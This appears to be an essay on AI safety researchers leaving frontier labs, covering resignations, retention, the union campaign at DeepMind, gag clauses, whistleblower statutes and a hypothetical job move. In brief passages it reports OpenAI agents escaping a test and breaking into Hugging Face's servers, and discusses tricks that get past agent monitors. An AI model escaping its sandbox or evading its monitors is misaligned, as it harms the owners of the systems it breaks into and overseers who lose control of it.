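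Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September had the most visible effect. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, said that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. People had resigned from labs with similar warnings before, but this time important staff who remained at the company publicly agreed, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Coxon's exit thus led others to use their voice, whereas Hirschman described exit draining voice from an organization.

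Public attention to AI risk rose sharply in the following days, and the heads of frontier labs called for a slowdown (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*). It is hard to know how much Coxon's post contributed to these calls. A lab also gives up little by calling for an industry-wide slowdown unless it acts on the call. Still, Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI to build a more careful lab, and one of Anthropic's safety leaders now agreed that it was gambling too.

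David Robinson criticized OpenAI's culture after three and a half years there, during which he wrote the safety reports for 12 launches (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). In an essay for *The Atlantic* on October 3, he argued that trial and error had served OpenAI well but had become too dangerous as its models grew more capable. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where slow planning and layers of backup keep a single mistake from causing a disaster. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his view that the company "sprints from one launch to the next".

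OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It did not present these measures as a response to Robinson. Earlier that week it had shelved the launch of a model that failed the company's safety tests, so internal checks could still stop a release without a public resignation.

It is unclear where most of the people who left in 2026 went. Sharma said he hoped to study poetry. In July, Chang (2026) reported in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* that several former OpenAI employees had already moved to Anthropic, but did not say they left over safety. Coxon and Robinson addressed the public and criticised AI companies in general, so moving to another lab would not have resolved their complaints.

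These protests are weaker evidence for free movement than Leike's move, because a noncompete would not have stopped anyone from publishing an essay or studying poetry. A nondisparagement clause, however, might have prevented the essay. Free movement may still have made such protests less risky, because a researcher who can return to the industry gives up less by resigning.

A critic who leaves a lab for a university can speak more freely but soon knows less about the newest models, while one who moves to another lab can still study them. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier and Bharat Chandar (2026) point out that lab researchers use models months before the public can, and warn that expertise is concentrating in the labs as they hire from universities.

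### Pay and the flow of staff

Most researchers who change labs publish no essay, and many probably move for money or more interesting work. In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire estimated from public career data that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and for DeepMind the ratio was nearly eleven to one.

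These figures are more than a year old and do not separate safety researchers from other staff. They are consistent with the idea that staff prefer a lab with a reputation for caution, but Anthropic was also growing fast, and its rising value would have attracted people who cared mainly about their shares. The retention rates suggest that a lab can keep its staff without noncompetes, since Anthropic's rate was slightly higher than that of DeepMind, which uses them in London.

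High pay doesn't necessarily weaken the argument for accountability. If all the leading labs pay well, a researcher who objects to one of them can leave on principle without much personal sacrifice. But employees usually forfeit unvested shares when they leave, so someone at a lab that is about to go public may feel unable to leave, even in California.

A more serious problem is that labs can offer more money to staff who might leave. OpenAI paid special bonuses to many of its researchers and engineers in August 2025, while Meta was recruiting them. A manager who fears losing staff may find it easier to raise everyone's pay than to delay a launch. The risk of losing staff changes a lab's safety practices only if enough of the people who are hard to replace would refuse the money, and if managers know what would make them stay.

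### The union at Google DeepMind

DeepMind's London staff can't threaten to join a competitor so easily, because some of them face noncompetes of up to a year. In May 2026, after Google signed a deal with the Pentagon, many of them instead began campaigning for what would be the first union at a frontier lab (Nolan, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, 2026). They were also angry that in 2025 the company had dropped its commitment not to use their work for weapons or surveillance tools. The staff want a right to refuse projects on moral grounds and an independent ethics body, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Of the union's members at DeepMind who voted, 98% supported asking for recognition.

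Management refused to recognise the union voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service. About 1,200 employees will soon vote on whether the union should negotiate for them. Steinhorn (2026) spoke to two of the organisers for *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, and they hope more than half the office will take part. Both thought their skills gave them unusual bargaining power, since DeepMind worries about losing staff and would struggle to train replacements quickly. A strike would use that power without requiring anyone to resign, though one former employee who supports the union said the staff were not close to striking.

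That former employee, Sofia Liguori, had helped with the union campaign before she resigned over what she saw as a lack of human oversight in DeepMind's military contracts. She then made public a clause in her contract that barred staff from criticising DeepMind for life. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported that Google has since said it will ease the clause for new hires, and Steinhorn adds that it is looking at changing existing contracts too. Current employees say the bad publicity may also have made managers more cautious with the union. Although the campaign lost a supporter, Liguori's exit seems to have strengthened those who stayed.

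The staff have made less progress on military work. Google argues that a union could negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay, and the law largely supports it. When a British union wins recognition through the statutory process, the employer must bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but not over which customers it serves. Winning the vote would give the staff a way to press their ethical demands, but Google could lawfully refuse to negotiate over them.

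The union campaign at DeepMind is consistent with Hirschman's idea that people complain more when leaving is hard, but noncompetes may not be the reason for it. Britain's union recognition process and the Pentagon deal could have produced a campaign without them. If Parliament restricts noncompetes and long garden leave, DeepMind's staff could back their demands with a threat to join a competitor, but some of the union's most committed supporters might also leave.

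## What a safety researcher can take, say and do when changing employers

People who worry that departing researchers spread capabilities and people who want researchers free to leave should both welcome it when a safety researcher takes safety methods to a new employer. A reliable way to catch a model deceiving its testers, for example, does more good in every lab than in one. But safety methods often involve confidential details of a lab's models and computer systems, and confidentiality agreements make no general exception for safety.

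### What a leaver may carry

Departing researchers may use their general skill and anything already public, such as published papers and open-source code. That skill includes knowing how to design tests that a model can't easily recognise as tests. They may not take files, private code, test questions or unpublished results. In principle, they also may not use a confidential list they have memorised rather than copied. The judge in xAI's suit against OpenAI held that a Californian lab may ask candidates about past projects. Candidates must still leave confidential details out of their answers.

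English law gives fairly wide freedom to employees who leave with only what they remember. In *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986), a sales manager left a company that sold fresh chicken from refrigerated vans and set up a competitor. He and his new staff used what they knew of the company's customers, routes and prices. The Court of Appeal found no breach of duty. It held that, unless a contract adds further restraints, former employees must keep trade secrets and similarly sensitive information confidential but may use ordinary business knowledge that has become part of their own skill. An AI lab's unpublished results are more sensitive than the sales information in this case, so a researcher could not rely heavily on it.

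It is especially hard to decide what a departing researcher can share about monitoring. Suppose a researcher builds software that watches a lab's AI agents for misbehaviour. The basic idea, having a second model read each action and flag suspicious ones, is public. Much of the monitor's value lies in details, such as which logs it reads and which tricks have got past it. Another lab would badly want to know about those tricks, because its own agents might try them. But describing them would also reveal holes in the first lab's security.

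The results of a failed experiment can be a trade secret. The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for California's statute, gives the example of expensive research proving that a process will not work. A researcher who tells new colleagues that a certain monitor failed at the old lab may be disclosing a trade secret, even though the warning could prevent an accident.

An evaluator who changes labs may carry knowledge of how to improve a model's capabilities as well as safety methods. To find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon, testers try to get the best possible performance out of it with better prompts, extra tools and further training. The same techniques can improve a commercial product. Test questions also need protection, because a model trained on leaked questions may pass the test without being any safer.

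Publishing before leaving avoids many of these problems. In December 2023, five months before Jan Leike left OpenAI, his team there published its work on using weak models to supervise stronger ones, so he could build on it openly at Anthropic. Labs can also share findings with outsiders without anyone changing jobs. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and reviewed confidential evidence. Each company decided which of its non-public evidence METR could publish, but none had editorial control. This arrangement depends on the lab's consent, and staff who share information without that consent risk their jobs.

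### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026). The three were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*, 2026).

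The researchers sent a letter giving their side to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and posted it publicly. Korbak wrote separately that OpenAI had told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details.

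Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve people's ability to monitor advanced models. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI replied on October 9 that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust.

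Much of what the two sides have said could be true at once. Korbak and Balesni both describe contact with outsiders as part of their work, while OpenAI objects to how the three handled information. OpenAI could have wanted METR's investigation to succeed and still have objected to someone bypassing its controls. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows that OpenAI had such controls, since the investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and OpenAI could redact confidential information from their report. But OpenAI could also have used a minor breach as a pretext for removing critics.

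To judge between these explanations, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, what permission they had, and how OpenAI treats similar lapses by staff who don't work on safety. In its statements up to October 9, OpenAI disclosed none of this, nor did it say which organisation received the information. Korbak's account suggests that it was METR, but does not establish that METR was the organisation in the *Journal*'s report, or that all three cases involved the same one. ABC News reported no specific allegation against Wang.

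OpenAI had dismissed researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024, Woo and Palazzolo of The Information reported that it had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning. Aschenbrenner later said that he had sent a document about future safety measures to three outside researchers for comment, after checking it for sensitive material. Balesni's defence is very similar. The employer usually decides what counts as confidential, even if an employee sincerely thinks a document is harmless.

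California's ban on noncompetes left all of these people free to join a competitor immediately, but it gave them no right to discuss their work with outsiders while OpenAI employed them, or to share the company's confidential information after they left. Korbak, Balesni and Wang also warned that the way OpenAI had talked about their dismissals had discouraged colleagues who stayed from disagreeing openly about safety.

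### Promises not to criticise a former employer

A confidentiality agreement lets researchers say that their old lab is reckless, as long as they reveal no confidential facts, but a nondisparagement clause can forbid that criticism too. In May 2024, days after Leike resigned, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade departing staff to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which was pay they had already earned and was probably worth millions of dollars for many of them. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he said the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

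Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Piper then published company documents with his signature that allowed OpenAI to take back vested equity. Within days of her first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel theirs. It also released them from their nondisparagement obligations, except where the company had made the same promise in return.

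Google DeepMind's clause works differently because many staff accepted it when they took the job. Sofia Liguori resigned on October 20, 2026, and then defied the clause. She had been prepared to lose her job for her activism, but told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that the risk of "being sued by Google is different".

Her disclosure led colleagues in Britain to check their contracts, and dozens joined an internal discussion of the clause. One told the *Washington Post* that if Google can't enforce the clause, its purpose is "to basically intimidate people" (Wilkins). A Google executive then told staff that the company would not enforce it against people who had left. Google also stopped including the ban on criticism after employment in contracts for new hires, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). A spokesperson said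 that Google had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility" (The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*).

Staff still want Google to amend the contracts they have signed, and as of early November it had not done so. A statement to staff gives them less certainty than OpenAI's release gave its former employees. If Google sued anyway, a former employee could argue that they had relied on its assurance, but they would have to do so in court. The assurance also covers only people who have left, so current staff who criticise Google in public still risk discipline.

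Confidentiality agreements would remain in force even if researchers were fully released from these clauses. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from DeepMind published an open letter saying that such agreements kept them from voicing concerns about AI's risks. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that the signatories gave few details of the recklessness they alleged. Under the agreements they described, details were the riskiest thing for them to disclose. Critics who are free to express an opinion but can't publish their evidence may persuade fewer people.

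### Legal protection for whistleblowers

Three statutes let researchers disclose some confidential information to particular people.

| Law | Who can use it | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | The state's attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem |
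| The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 | Any individual, including a contractor | A trade secret, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law | A government official or lawyer, in confidence, or a court, under seal |
| Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 | Workers, including former employees and many contractors | Information that they reasonably believe is in the public interest and tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal duty, a danger to health or safety, environmental damage, a miscarriage of justice or a cover-up | The employer, a lawyer or a designated regulator, and others, including the press, under stricter conditions |

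SB 53 forbids developers to punish covered employees for these reports or to use contracts to prevent them. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report internally.

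SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do this in one of a few ways, such as helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The definition might cover a researcher's fear that an unreleased model could help someone make such a weapon, but probably not a concern that a chatbot was making lonely users dependent on it. SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so an employee can report that a developer skipped a test it had promised to run without proving that this endangered anyone.

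An engineer outside the safety team who discovers the same problem may not count as a covered employee. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the engineer for reporting a suspected legal violation to the government or a manager, but not for reporting a risk that breaks no law.

SB 53 protects disclosures to certain recipients, and neither METR nor a newspaper is among them. Even if Korbak, Balesni and Wang were covered employees, the section would not obviously protect anything they shared with an outside nonprofit. They would have a better claim if they had raised a qualifying danger with managers and could show that this contributed to their dismissal. It is not publicly known whether they raised one.

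The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity from liability under federal and state trade secret law, but it does not stop an employer from firing someone. It also may not protect people who take documents. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an employee took company files and gave them to his lawyer. A federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the employer's suit at the outset because it could not yet tell whether he had met the conditions for immunity.

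Britain's law covers a wider range of dangers and can apply even if nobody has broken a law. It also voids any agreement, including DeepMind's lifetime clause, to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. But workers who go to the press must reasonably believe that what they say is substantially true and must not act for personal gain. Usually, they must also have raised the matter with the employer or a regulator first, or have good reason to expect retaliation or a cover-up. A moral objection to a military contract may not qualify, and a tribunal would decide only after the researcher had spoken. The list of designated regulators also predates frontier AI, so it is unclear which regulator should receive a warning about a dangerous model.

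### Two researchers join the same lab

Suppose Maya tests models at a lab in San Francisco and Tom does the same job at Google DeepMind in London. Both accept offers from a second San Francisco lab and resign in January 2027. Tom's contract requires three months' notice and includes a twelve-month noncompete.

Maya can start in January, because her old lab can't enforce a noncompete and California law requires no notice from most employees. Tom's notice period ends in April 2027 and his noncompete ends in April 2028. If his contract, like many in Britain, subtracts garden leave from the noncompete, and he spends his whole notice period at home on garden leave, he can start in January 2028. If Parliament capped noncompetes at three months and applied the cap to existing contracts, he could start in July 2027, but the government has not said what its law will cover. He also needs permission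 to work in the United States.

Tom could argue that twelve months is unreasonable for someone who tests models and does not train them. Google could answer that he knows the weaknesses of its unreleased models and how to get the best performance from them. The outcome would depend on his actual work. Moving to California early would be risky, because SB 699 might help him there but an English court could still order him to honour his contract.

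Maya's new employer pays her from her first day, and Tom would probably receive his salary while he waits. Business Insider reported that DeepMind keeps paying staff under noncompetes and bases the length partly on each person's importance to the company, according to a summary in heise online's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year*. English law does not generally require pay during a noncompete, so Tom should check that his contract promises it. Unless he is on garden leave, he could probably work at a university in the meantime.

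Tom could lose more in equity than from the delay in salary. Suppose £300,000 of his Google shares vest each year. During garden leave he is still an employee, so they may continue to vest, depending on the rules of the share plan. During a noncompete after his job ends, vesting normally stops, and he could lose the full £300,000. He may also receive fewer shares from his new employer. If the lab promises Tom and Maya $1 million in shares each and the price rises by half before Tom starts, he receives a third fewer shares than Maya. Maya forfeits her unvested shares when she resigns, but can start earning new ones at once.

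Neither researcher may take test questions, code or internal results, and both should return any copies they have at home. They may keep published papers and their own employment contracts. Tom will still have a duty of confidentiality after his year away, although some of what he knows may become public during that time. If either researcher wants to reuse an unpublished method, it is safest to get the old lab's written permission before leaving.

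A safety researcher who changes employers may say publicly that her old lab releases models too quickly, unless she has signed a nondisparagement clause. She may not publish confidential test results to prove it. If she thinks the results reveal a catastrophic risk, SB 53 lets her take them to California's attorney general. It would be safer to do this before she resigns, because the statute refers to employees and doesn't expressly mention former ones.

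Tom has to be more careful about timing. Google's assurance covers former staff, and he remains an employee during any garden leave, so it may not protect him until that leave ends. British law would protect a qualifying disclosure at any point. American trade secret immunity might not protect him from an English claim for breach of confidence, so he should get advice in both countries before giving Google's documents to an American official.
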